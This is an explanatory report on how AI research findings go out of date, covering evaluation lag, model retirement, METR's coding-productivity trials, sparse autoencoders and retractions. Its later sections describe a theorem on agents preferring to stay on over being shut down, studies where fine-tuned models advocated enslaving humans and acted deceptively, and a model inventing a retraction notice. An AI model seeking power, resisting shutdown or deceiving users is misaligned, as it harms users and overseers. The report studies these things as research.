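The first five rows use the actual test date where a paper gives one. Assuming a longer delay puts the tests at a time when the best model was weaker, so the gap shrinks. If most authors ran their tests a year before publication, the headline figure would almost match the figure for papers that give a test date.

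The two figures also describe different sets of papers. For example, 28% of medical papers gave a test date, compared with 5% of programming papers. Authors who record the date may take more care to use a recent model. The audit can't show how much of the difference between the two figures comes from the assumed dates and how much from the choice of papers.

The estimated gap also depends on which model "ChatGPT" is taken to mean. Gringras and Salahshoor found 189 papers that said only "ChatGPT" in the abstract but named the OpenAI model in the full text. In 119 of them the real gap was smaller than the audit had assumed, and in the other 70 it was the same. The assumption in the table's last row makes the gap too small, because authors often used an older model than the best one available. The typical paper trailed the best model under every assumption, but the size of the gap is far too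 uncertain to state as precisely as 10.45.

### What the gap means in months

At 14 points a year, 10.45 points is about nine months:

10.45 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 9

This is slightly less than the gap between GPT-5, released in August 2025, and GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026. The number of months that a given point difference represents depends on the period, though. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the best models gained about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. At the earlier pace, a gain of 10.45 points would take nearly 16 months.

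Recent models have beaten the 14-point trend. Starting from GPT-5's score of 150, that trend would have brought the best model to about 169 by early December 2026. A chart by Globaia, based on Epoch's data, shows it at 174. If this faster pace continues, papers will fall ten points behind sooner than they used to.

The gap between the models a paper tested and the best available models keeps growing after publication. The first row of the table gives the closest estimate of the gap on publication day, 14.84 points. If the best models improve by 14 points a year, the gap a year later would be about 29 points, or two years of progress. That is roughly the difference between GPT-4o, from May 2024, and Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026. A policymaker who cites a year-old paper as evidence of what AI can't do may be describing models two years behind the best.

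### Claims about "AI" and the VERSIO-AI checklist

Old results do less harm when readers can see which model they concern. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about AI or language models in general instead of the models tested. A study of GPT-4o mini with no tools might conclude that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis". The odds that an abstract generalises in this way rose by about 23% a year. Gringras and Salahshoor used a DeepSeek model to classify the abstracts, then corrected its results using 231 papers they had coded themselves. The estimate therefore depends on the coders' judgement, and ranges from 50.2% to 58.6% depending on which coder's labels are used alone.

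Papers also often omit the settings used in their tests. Many recent models can work through a problem at length before answering, and users can switch this reasoning mode on or off. Among papers that tested such models, 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts stated which setting the researchers used. Gringras and Salahshoor cite tests by METR in which a model's setup affected some results much more than the model version did. Even a paper on the current best model can therefore give a poor idea of what that model can do.

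Their remedy is VERSIO-AI, a reporting checklist with 13 items.

| Part of the checklist | What authors report |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version; provider and means of access; dates of the tests |
| Comparison | Where the model stands in its family and why the authors chose it; whether the paper is about the best models, those in practical use or one tier; what they compared it with |
| Settings | Reasoning mode; amount of reasoning; tools; surrounding software; prompting method |
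| Results | Sampling settings and number of runs; whether the conclusions match the evidence |

A paper can state in a few sentences which model it tested, when, and with what settings. An invented example is "On 3–7 May 2026 we tested gpt-5.4-mini, a cheaper model than its developer's best, with reasoning switched off and no tools." A company that runs the same model with tools would then know that the result might not apply to its system.

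Gringras and Salahshoor want journals to reject a paper without review if it omits the exact model version, the kind of model its claims are about, or the reasoning mode. A missing test date would not be grounds for such a rejection, even though missing dates are the main reason their own estimates range so widely. The separate VERSIO-AI specification requires both the date and the version, and Gringras and Salahshoor have not yet reconciled the two rules. The specification's rule is better for anyone who needs to know whether a claim is still current.

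### Why clinical trials test older models

In the audit, the median gap was 12.63 points for journal papers and 2.91 for arXiv papers. Iacono found a similar difference in model age. But the two groups contain different kinds of research, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap peer review causes.

For *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) collected 11,628 records for January 2023 to June 2026 from PubMed, an index of biomedical research. They could calculate an evaluation lag for the 5,775 records that named a datable model in the title or abstract. The mean lag rose from about 4 months at the start of 2023 to about 18 months in the second quarter of 2026.

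Some increase in the mean lag was inevitable, because a model with no successors in its family gets a month older every month. If researchers had kept testing the 2023 mix of model families, the mean lag would have reached about 33 months. Researchers offset a little over half of that growth by moving to newer models.

The median preprint had tested a model released 3 months earlier, and the median randomised trial one released 21 months earlier. Randomised trials are usually the strongest evidence about whether a treatment or tool helps patients, so the best-designed studies were also among the least current. Only half of the trials that named a model gave details such as a version or access date in the title or abstract, compared with 83% of studies that compared models.

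Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the trials' lag to the choice of model rather than to slow research. They found that 62% of the trials had tested a model family that its developer no longer updated, compared with 16% of the preprints. Among studies of families still in development, trials were no further behind than other studies, but this group included only 22 trials.

The method also makes delays from slow research hard to detect. Suppose a team began a trial of GPT-3.5 in 2023, when it was widely used, and published in 2025. Bin Tareaf and colleagues would count this as a choice to test a discontinued family, even though the model was out of date only because the trial took two years. For a family still in development, they used the date of its latest release before publication, whichever version the trial had tested, so their measure leaves out part of the delay. Slow research may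 therefore matter more than they conclude.

Their practical suggestion is useful either way. Researchers could design a trial that lets them replace the model partway through, and study how people work with it. A hospital could then learn, for example, whether doctors notice a chatbot's mistakes, without tying the whole result to one version. The researchers would still need to record which version served each patient, in case the versions performed differently.

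### How long scientists keep using a model

Results also become harder to check when other researchers stop using the same model. In *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, Trišović (2026) tracked 62 models across 108,514 papers that cited them, using an AI classifier to separate papers whose research used a model from those that only mentioned it. Trišović then measured how long each model took to reach its peak use, and its lifespan, the time its yearly use stayed at or above half that peak.

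Models released a year later reached their peak 27% sooner on average and had a 23% shorter lifespan. This adds up quickly. If a model released in one year had a lifespan of four years, the typical model released three years later would have:

4 × 0.77³ ≈ 1.8 years

Models released in 2019 took about four years to reach their peak, while models released in 2023 took about a year and a half. The year of release predicted a model's lifespan much better than its size, its design or whether anyone could download it.

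The estimates for the newest models are fragile. Trišović fitted a simple curve to each model's yearly use counts up to 2025. A model from 2023 has at most three counts, and the curve can pass exactly through any three points, so the fit provides no way to estimate its error. Trišović also had to leave out models whose use was still rising, which excluded some of the longest-lived recent ones. The trend remained without the youngest models, so its direction is more certain than its exact rate.

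As a model falls out of use, fewer people have a reason to rerun results about it, though this doesn't make the results wrong. The best time to get a second opinion on a safety test is therefore while the model is still popular.

### What happens when a company retires a model

Researchers need the original model to replicate a result, and companies regularly withdraw old models. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to find the models named in PubMed abstracts from 2022 to March 2026, then looked up retirement dates for the 50 most common. This gave 8,931 mentions in 5,242 papers, counting each model once per paper.

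In about 42% of the mentions, the company had already retired the model when the paper appeared or was due to retire it within two years. In 256 cases, or 2.9%, the model was retired before publication. Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2025, 16 months after its release. A third of the 172 papers that used it appeared after its retirement, and readers of these later papers could never have repeated the work through Anthropic's service.

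The problem has grown since the period the study covers. Wolfrath and colleagues list 23 October 2026 as the retirement date for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, two of the three most common models in their sample, and 11 December 2026 for GPT-5, which at least 170 of the papers used. Companies sometimes change these dates, so anyone planning a replication should check the current schedule.

Once a model is no longer available, other researchers can only repeat a study of it on a different model. If they get a different result, they can't tell whether the first study was wrong or the models behave differently. Suppose a preprint reports that a chatbot, since retired, deceived its users in 30% of trials, and a second team finds that its successor does so in 2%. The original finding may be correct but out of date because the company fixed the problem, or it may be wrong because the researchers mistook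 ordinary errors for deception.

If the authors saved the model's full answers, other researchers can still check part of the work by scoring those answers again. That would expose a scoring error like the one in this example, but it wouldn't show whether the behaviour appears under slightly different instructions.

Models that anyone can download avoid the problem, since researchers can keep a copy and run it indefinitely. They made up only 12% of the mentions. Companies' closed models made up 78%, and the rest were products such as Microsoft Copilot, which have no published version history. A closed model may also change before it is retired. Trišović cites research that found the behaviour of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed within three months.

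### When an old result still holds

Gringras and Salahshoor point out that a result from an older model isn't necessarily wrong. They didn't rerun any of the studies in their audit, so they don't know how many conclusions would change with a newer model.

Gringras and Salahshoor did run one indirect test. If researchers often underestimated AI because they had used weak models, papers with negative conclusions should have larger gaps than papers with positive ones. Overall, the gap was 0.29 points smaller for negative papers, with a margin of error of about half a point either way, so the difference wasn't significant. In journals, however, negative papers had slightly larger gaps, and on arXiv they had smaller ones. The test is also weak because the papers covered different tasks. Even the best model might fail at a very hard task, while an old model could succeed at an easy one. The test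 doesn't support the idea that old models explain most negative findings, but it doesn't show that those findings still hold.

The best model is also the wrong comparison for many applied systems. For a company that answers customers' questions with a small, cheap model, a careful paper about that model may be more useful than one about the most capable model on the market. Gringras and Salahshoor planned to repeat their analysis using affordable models as the standard, but they lacked the historical prices, so the size of the gap for models in everyday use is unknown.

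Findings about people often change more slowly than scores, as Iacono's classification suggests, but these findings can also depend on the model. For example, staff who ignore a monitor because of its false alarms might pay attention to a more accurate one. This dependence matters for METR's study of programmers' productivity, discussed in the next section.

The most useful evidence on how quickly safety findings go out of date comes from testing successive generations of models. The second Key Update, for example, reports falling success rates for prompt injection, which made earlier figures out of date even though the weakness persisted. A company could use the older results to justify a defence against prompt injection, but it would need new figures to estimate how many attacks would get through.

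Testing tools can also go out of date. Many safety tests use one AI model as a judge to decide whether another model's answers are dangerous. Trišović cites a 2025 study by Singh and colleagues, who found that judges trained on the answers of existing models performed poorly on answers from newer ones. A company that reruns last year's refusal test on a new model with last year's judge may therefore get an inaccurate score. It should have people check a sample of the judge's decisions before it trusts the result.

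## Four findings and what later work did to them

To learn what became of a study's conclusions, we have to follow them from publication to the present, because the age of the models studied isn't enough to tell. Four well-known examples had very different histories: a trial of AI coding tools, a method for reading models' internal workings, a theorem about power, and the discovery that training a model on one bad habit can make its behaviour worse in general.

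### METR's trial of AI coding tools

AI companies use their own models to help build the next ones, so the time that AI saves programmers matters for forecasting how fast AI will improve. METR measured it in a randomised trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The programmers listed real tasks from those projects and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

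Earlier field studies had counted lines of code or completed changes, which AI can increase without getting more work done. METR avoided this by fixing each task before the coin flip and measuring how long it took:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

Over 246 tasks, programmers took 19% longer with AI than without it, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. A task that took an hour without AI would have taken about 71 minutes with it. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had forecast cuts of 39% and 38%, respectively.

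METR released the paper as a preprint in July 2025 and later made the data public. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) reproduced the 19% exactly from those data, but a method better suited to a sample of 16 people gave an interval from −0.2% to +41.6%, which just includes zero. Lijo also found that AI could have helped on anything from 3% to 82% of the tasks. The range is wide because each programmer did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so nobody knows how long it would have taken the other way. Lijo does not think METR chose the wrong method, and METR's own appendix showed several alternatives.

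METR worried from the start that people would overgeneralise the result. In an article about how it presented the study, METR said it suspected the slowdown might not hold for other ways of working or for future models. It considered leading with the gap between what programmers believed and what happened, for which it had stronger evidence, but decided that it should state a measured slowdown plainly. It put as much context as it could into the title and subtitle of the main graph, because many people would see only the graph. The paper's title also includes "Early-2025", which ties the result to the tools of that period. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) calls the finding a snapshot of early-2025 abilities in a specific setting.

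### Why the follow-up could not settle the question

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. It included 57 programmers, ten of them from the original trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR published the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026).

| Group | Programmers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
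| Returning programmers, late 2025 | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New programmers, late 2025 | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later estimates suggest that AI saves time, but both intervals include zero. METR also considered the data unreliable because people had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part in a study that would forbid it for half of their tasks. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take twenty.

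Suppose, for example, that a programmer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the others. The true saving is 5 hours out of 20, or 25%. If the programmer withholds three of the five tasks that AI speeds up from the experiment, the remaining seven take 14 hours by hand and 12 with AI, so the measured saving falls to 14%.

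Other problems made the data harder to interpret. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from working without AI. Some participants didn't finish tasks on which AI was forbidden, and one finished none of them. Those who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long they had spent on each task. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding programmers up more than in early 2025, but that its data were "only very weak evidence" of how much more.

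This case suggests that dating and rechecking each claim is not always enough. METR repeated its study with a larger sample and almost the same design, but the tools had changed how people worked, so the design no longer produced a clear result. METR is now considering shorter and better-paid experiments, and experiments in which everyone does the same assigned tasks. It could also assign each programmer to use AI for all tasks or none. Programmers could then no longer withhold individual tasks, but more of them might refuse to join.

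### How people quote the 19%

The original figure is still widely used. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a July 2026 study of programmers at one company, cites it as "more recent evidence" that is less optimistic than earlier trials, five months after METR published the follow-up. In the same month, Sina ran it in the headline *AI写代码导致开发者效率下降19%* (2026), which translates as "Writing code with AI makes developers 19% less efficient". IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* reports the slowdown without mentioning the later results.

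Research papers were still citing METR's study in autumn 2026, including *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (October) and *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (November). The November paper at least states that METR studied only experienced programmers.

The follow-up has also caused confusion, partly because METR described its result as "a speedup of -18%". Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding*, a review of research on AI-written software, state that the new experiment left the estimate for the original group "essentially unchanged". They appear to have read −18% as a slowdown. Their table lists the first trial as "–19% (slowdown)" and the second as −18%, as if the two agreed, but the estimate had changed from a slowdown to a speedup.

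Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, warns of the opposite mistake, citing posts that claimed METR had found an 18% productivity boost even though METR had said its data could not support a reliable figure. Even if the estimate were sound, 18% less time would mean about 22% more work per hour (1 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 1.22). Anyone who quotes such a result should write "tasks took 18% less time" instead of "−18%", which readers could misinterpret, and include the interval.

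### What METR has measured since

METR has since tried other methods, but none is a straightforward replacement for the trial. For *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), it gave a language model 5,305 records of work that seven of its staff had done with Claude Code, a programming agent. The model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. The estimates were 1.5 to 13 times as long as the staff had spent. METR treats these multiples as a soft upper limit on the real gain, because people choose tasks that suit AI and take on some they would otherwise have skipped.

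In a note from May, METR (2026) worked through an example of why the choice of tasks matters so much. An engineer works eight hours a day and splits them equally between writing documents and making changes to code, each of which takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a code change. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, but now completes four documents and eight code changes instead of four of each. There are three reasonable ways to state the gain:

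- The old workload of four documents and four changes took 8 hours and now takes 6, a gain of 33%.
- The new workload of four documents and eight changes takes 8 hours and would once have taken 12, a gain of 50%.
- The value of the engineer's output rises by an amount between these two. If value is the square root of documents multiplied by changes, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, a gain of 41%.

The gap widens as AI gets faster at some tasks and not at others. If a code change had taken five hours without AI and one hour with it, the three gains would be 67%, 200% and 124%. METR's original trial probably measured something between the first two, because the programmers chose their tasks knowing they might or might not have AI.

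METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The typical respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI and to produce 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. METR is cautious about these answers because programmers in the original trial badly misjudged their own speed. Its own staff, who knew about that result, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could examine the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

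Anthropic stated that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. The conclusion is Kwa's personal opinion, others at METR disagree with it, and it assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. METR has also published an *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which its home page features alongside the early-2025 trial.

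Most of this evidence suggests that current tools save programmers time, but none of it comes from a new randomised trial. The slowdown finding is therefore probably out of date for current tools, and nobody has a reliable number to replace it. The finding that programmers misjudge how much AI helps them will probably hold up longer, as METR expected, though it also needs testing on people with more practice.

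Peer review could have improved the original paper slightly. A good statistical reviewer might have insisted on the wider interval, which would have made the headline less definite. But no reviewer in 2025 could have measured the effect of tools that did not yet exist, and METR had already put the most useful warning in the title.

### The promise of sparse autoencoders

A language model turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers called activations. Each number is the output of one artificial neuron. Researchers would like to read concepts such as "this request is harmful" directly from these numbers. The standard view is that they can't do this one neuron at a time, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

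A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to untangle the mixture. It rewrites a list of activations *x* as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ, with most of the *f* values equal to zero

Each *d* is a direction the autoencoder learns, ideally one that stands for a single concept, and each *f* measures how strongly that concept is present. In the usual method, training minimises the error in rebuilding *x* plus a penalty on the sum of the *f* values, which pushes the autoencoder to use as few concepts as it can. If the method worked well, a company could monitor a "deception" feature as a doctor checks for a marker in a blood test.

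Peer-reviewed papers supported the early optimism about sparse autoencoders. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) presented a version that improved on the usual training method. They all worked at Google DeepMind, whose interpretability team had named scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models as one of its two main goals. Other researchers used autoencoders to remove bias from a classifier and to find unwanted features in a model of human preferences.

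The preprint of *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) points out that each of these successes concerned a single example, and that the researchers had not always compared their method with strong alternatives. It also notes that researchers had published few negative results.

### Simpler methods did as well or better

In March 2025 the same DeepMind team, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, published negative results. They had tested whether autoencoders help detect harmful intent in users' requests that differ from those in the training data. A real filter has to handle such requests, since attackers don't limit themselves to familiar wording.

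The competing method was a linear probe, one of the simplest classifiers. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. It needs labelled examples but no dictionary of concepts. The probes beat the autoencoders and needed much less compute. Because of this and related work, the team gave basic research on autoencoders a lower priority. It published the results as a forum post because it decided they didn't suit a paper.

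A separate project, this one peer-reviewed, reached a similar conclusion. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, ICML 2025) found that autoencoders initially looked promising for spotting misleading patterns and poor-quality data, but that simple methods achieved similar results. The paper did not rule out that autoencoders help with other tasks.

The researchers published a more favourable forum post a few months before the paper. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe the new results as "substantially more negative". Encouraging results had misled them several times, and they report that the autoencoders' advantage disappeared whenever they looked hard for a strong simple method. They had wanted autoencoders to do better, which makes the negative result more convincing.

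Direct evidence also shows that autoencoders can find the wrong concepts. For *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from features they had chosen, so they knew which ones an autoencoder should recover. The February 2026 preprint reports that autoencoders recovered only 9% of the true features. In the ICML version, three of the four designs tested recovered 7% to 9%, even though they accounted for around 71% of the variation in the data. A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right features, just as knowing that two numbers add up to 12 doesn't tell you whether they are 5 and 7 or 3 and 9.

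The ICML abstract no longer describes all autoencoders as failing the test, as the preprint's did. It is unclear whether reviewers asked for the change or the researchers made it themselves. Somebody who relies on the preprint may repeat a broader claim than the published one.

### The return to single neurons

Some researchers have recently questioned the assumption that had made autoencoders seem necessary. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most individual neurons are understandable. He estimated that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, if one looks at their positive and negative activations separately. In November, Anthropic researchers reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts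 at once.

If this holds for other models, researchers may not need the dictionary for many purposes. But autoencoders also looked good before people tested them against simple alternatives on practical tasks, and readable neurons aren't necessarily useful. A sensible next step would be to try the new approach on the DeepMind team's test on harmful requests.

Peer review could have helped here more than it could have helped METR, because reviewers could have asked for a comparison with linear probes from the beginning. But the favourable papers passed review, and the researchers themselves made most of the corrections. A company that ignored forum posts would have missed DeepMind's reason for changing course, and one that waited for the ICML paper would have learned the project's conclusion months after the preprint appeared.

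### A theorem about power-seeking

Some arguments about AI risk start from the idea that almost any goal gives an AI system a reason to acquire power, because resources and freedom of action help achieve most goals. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, stated a version of this idea mathematically. It appeared as a preprint in December 2019, and NeurIPS published it in 2021.

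The theorem concerns Markov decision processes, simplified worlds made up of states and actions that lead from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a score, and an optimal policy is a way of acting that earns the highest possible score over time. The power of a state is roughly the average score an optimal agent could earn from there across many possible reward functions, so a state that leaves more good options open has more power.

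The main argument is a matter of counting. Suppose that an agent can switch itself off, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among three others. Take any reward function under which the "off" state is best and swap its score with that of one of the three other states. The result is a reward function under which staying on is best. There are three such swaps, so reward functions that favour staying on outnumber those that favour switching off. If each final state has a random score from the same distribution, staying on is optimal with probability:

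3 ÷ (3 + 1) = 75%

With nine states to choose from, the figure would be 90%. Turner and colleagues prove a general form of this result for worlds with a certain kind of symmetry, including many where somebody can shut the agent down.

The paper also states the limits of its result. An appendix proves that an action which gives an agent more power isn't always more likely to be optimal, because seeking power can be a detour. In its example, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the first is optimal for only a third of reward functions and the second for two-thirds. The same numbers arise if one road leads to three towns and another reaches two of those towns sooner. If each town has a random score between 0 and 1, the best of three averages 3/4 and the best of two averages 2/3. But a traveller should take the longer road only if the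 third town is the best, which happens a third of the time. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), repeats these warnings.

Nobody has found an error that overturns the theorem. Turner objects to how people use it. In later comments on LessWrong, Turner regretted the time spent on the power-seeking theorems, admitted to sometimes imagining a retraction, and said the work made readers worse at reasoning about realistic trained systems.

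There are good reasons for the worry. The theorem describes optimal policies, whereas training produces a network that did well enough on its training tasks. Developers also don't pick reward functions at random, so a statement about "most" of them doesn't give the probability that a particular model will seek power. And a network trained with rewards doesn't necessarily make reward its goal, as Turner argued in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. A trained model might still seek power, but the evidence for that has to come from elsewhere, such as experiments on trained models.

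Peer review worked here, because the reviewers accepted a correct theorem. A retraction would wrongly suggest that the proof had failed. New model releases can't make the theorem outdated, because it isn't about any model. But the step from the theorem to a real system can fail, so a safety case that cites the theorem needs a separate argument that the model in question resembles an optimal policy in the relevant way. A careful reader of the paper can see that this argument is missing without knowing about Turner's later comments.

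### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues posted a preprint called *Emergent Misalignment*. They had fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes and doesn't tell the user. When asked questions unrelated to programming, the model sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, gave dangerous advice or acted deceptively.

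The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on a small set of questions the researchers had selected, and about 6% of the time on a wider set they had fixed in advance. The original GPT-4o gave none on the selected questions. Anyone quoting the result should therefore say which set of questions the figure comes from.

In one control experiment, the researchers trained another copy of the model on the same code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. That copy did not become broadly misaligned, so the code alone was not enough to cause the problem. The original model seems to have learned something more general from examples in which the assistant quietly harms the person it is supposed to help.

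Other teams soon found the same effect with different models and data. In June 2025 Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues reported in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports produced it. Some of their models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and even a model with only half a billion parameters showed the effect. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, published the same month, also found it in a model trained with reinforcement learning. OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to identify a "toxic persona" feature that helped predict the behaviour, so autoencoders did prove useful for at least one safety problem. Training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour.

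These studies were more convincing than exact repeats would have been. If the original effect had come from a quirk of GPT-4o or of that set of code, it would probably not have appeared with medical advice in a small open model.

ICML accepted the original paper in 2025, and Nature published an extended version in January 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. The main conclusion had survived, but there were several changes:

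- The highest rate of misaligned answers rose to about 50%, because the researchers had added tests of GPT-4.1, a newer model.
- New experiments followed how the misalignment developed during training.
- Others showed that it could arise in base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into chatbots.
- The article discussed what other teams had found since the preprint.

GPT-4.1's higher figure shows that a warning about an older model can still apply to a newer one. A company that assumed GPT-4.1 would be safer than GPT-4o in this respect would have been wrong.

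In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe the effect as "broad (yet uneven)", since a model can give harmful answers to some questions and behave normally on others. They could predict from a model's activations before the narrow training how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. They also tried different training schedules, but found no strong runs that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned in general.

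If the effect is uneven, a company that trains a model further on its own data needs to test it on a wide range of subjects, because reassuring answers to ten similar questions are weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. The company shouldn't treat 20% or 50% as an estimate for its own model, because the rate depends on the model, the training data and the questions.

Peer review improved the evidence slightly, since the Nature article is more complete than the first preprint. But independent teams had confirmed the central finding by June 2025, seven months before the article appeared. Someone deciding that summer whether to test for the problem had good reason to act on the preprint and its replications without waiting for the journal.

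### How each finding's standing changed

Four hand-picked cases cannot show how common each outcome is. These findings were also unusually famous, which is partly why other researchers checked them.

| Finding | How its standing changed | Whether peer review would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| AI tools slowed experienced programmers by 19% | Probably overtaken by newer models, with no reliable new figure | Slightly; reviewers might have asked for a wider interval |
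| Sparse autoencoders are a useful way to read models | Narrowed in scope after comparisons with simpler methods | Yes, if reviewers had demanded those comparisons earlier |
| Optimal policies tend to seek power | Held as mathematics, though its lead author objects to applying it to trained models | It had already passed; the problem lies in how readers apply it |
| Narrow training can cause broad misalignment | Replicated, then refined | Slightly; replications settled the main question first |

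## Whether corrections reach readers, and how to keep citations current

Five months after METR published newer results, researchers were still citing its earlier finding of a 19% slowdown as recent evidence. Someone who read only the original paper may not know about the follow-up. Retractions are a fairer test of whether corrections reach readers, because the publisher issues a formal notice and normally attaches it to the paper. If people miss even those notices, they are likely to miss a follow-up study or a forum comment.

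### Retracted papers that people go on citing

*Retracted scientific paper persists in new citations, study finds* (2021) reports that Jodi Schneider, who studies scholarly publishing at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, found researchers still citing a clinical trial 11 years after it was retracted for fraud. The trial had tested omega-3 supplements on people with a chronic lung disease. Massive Science, an online magazine, reports that 96% of the papers citing the trial did not mention the retraction.

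The pattern extends beyond that one trial. Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don’t change citation rates, new study finds* (2026) reports that researchers cite the vast majority of retracted papers as if they had never been retracted. The article describes a preprint about 172 papers that its authors had reported to journals in 2019 over suspected misconduct and irregular data. Editors issued notices of varying severity for some of them, but the notices made no difference to how often other researchers cited the papers. All 172 come from a single long-running case, so the result may not hold everywhere. When citations of a retracted paper do fall, the cause may be age, since most papers are cited less as they get older.

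Wikipedia has many volunteers who could correct a reference within minutes, but citations of retracted papers often go uncorrected. *When Collaborative Maintenance Falls Short* (2025) examined 1,181 such citations on English Wikipedia and classed 71.6% as problematic. According to Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds*, editors had added just over half of the citations before the retraction and had not updated them. They had added another fifth after the retraction without warning readers. Just over a quarter of the citations noted the retraction.

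Careful authors can still cite retracted work if the retraction comes after they finish writing. Enago's *Why Retractions Don’t Reach the Papers That Cite Them*, a blog post by a company that sells services to authors, discusses 204 papers that cited retracted work a median of 148 days after its retraction. Biomedical journals often take longer than that to publish a paper, so many of the authors had probably finished writing before the retraction. A check during drafting would have found nothing, so they needed to check again just before publication.

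### Whether chatbots and research assistants notice

Many people now ask AI systems to find and summarise research, and these systems could warn them about retracted or unreliable papers. *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns* (Thelwall, 2025), the first large test of this, had ChatGPT 4o-mini assess the quality of 217 retracted or otherwise questionable papers, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 answers mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 190 of the papers got fairly high scores.

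Nobody had asked the model about retractions, though, so it might have had the information and not used it. In that case, a better prompt would solve the problem. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, directly asked three downloadable models without internet access about 161 retracted papers that had received a lot of public attention. Every retraction was at least nine months older than the models' training data, so the models had a good chance to have picked it up.

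OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B recognised 29 of the 161 retracted papers (18%), Google's Gemma 3 recognised 25, and DeepSeek R1 19. Asking several models doesn't help much, because they tended to recognise the same papers. Together the three identified 36, only seven more than GPT OSS 120B alone. Even when a model correctly identified a paper as retracted, it often gave the wrong reason.

False alarms were rare. When the models saw the titles and abstracts of sound papers, they wrongly called one retracted in about 0.06% of their usable answers. That sounds negligible, but retracted papers are rare too. Suppose an assistant's store holds 10,000 papers, 20 of them retracted. At these rates, a model would flag about 4 of the 20, miss the other 16 and wrongly flag about 6 sound papers:

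20 × 0.18 ≈ 4 correct flags, and 9,980 × 0.0006 ≈ 6 false ones

More than half of its warnings would be wrong, and some would include an invented retraction notice. One of the models made up a detailed notice for a sound mathematics paper that included accusations of plagiarism.

The models did much better when the warning was in the text. Three papers in the comparison set turned out to have "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles, and the models, given the full text, recognised them as retracted in eight cases out of nine. Anyone running an assistant on stored papers should therefore add the notice to the stored title rather than rely on the model to remember it. Asking a model to look for errors instead is no use as a filter, because Gemma 3 reported "clear errors" in at least 97% of the articles from each of the eight journals in the comparison set.

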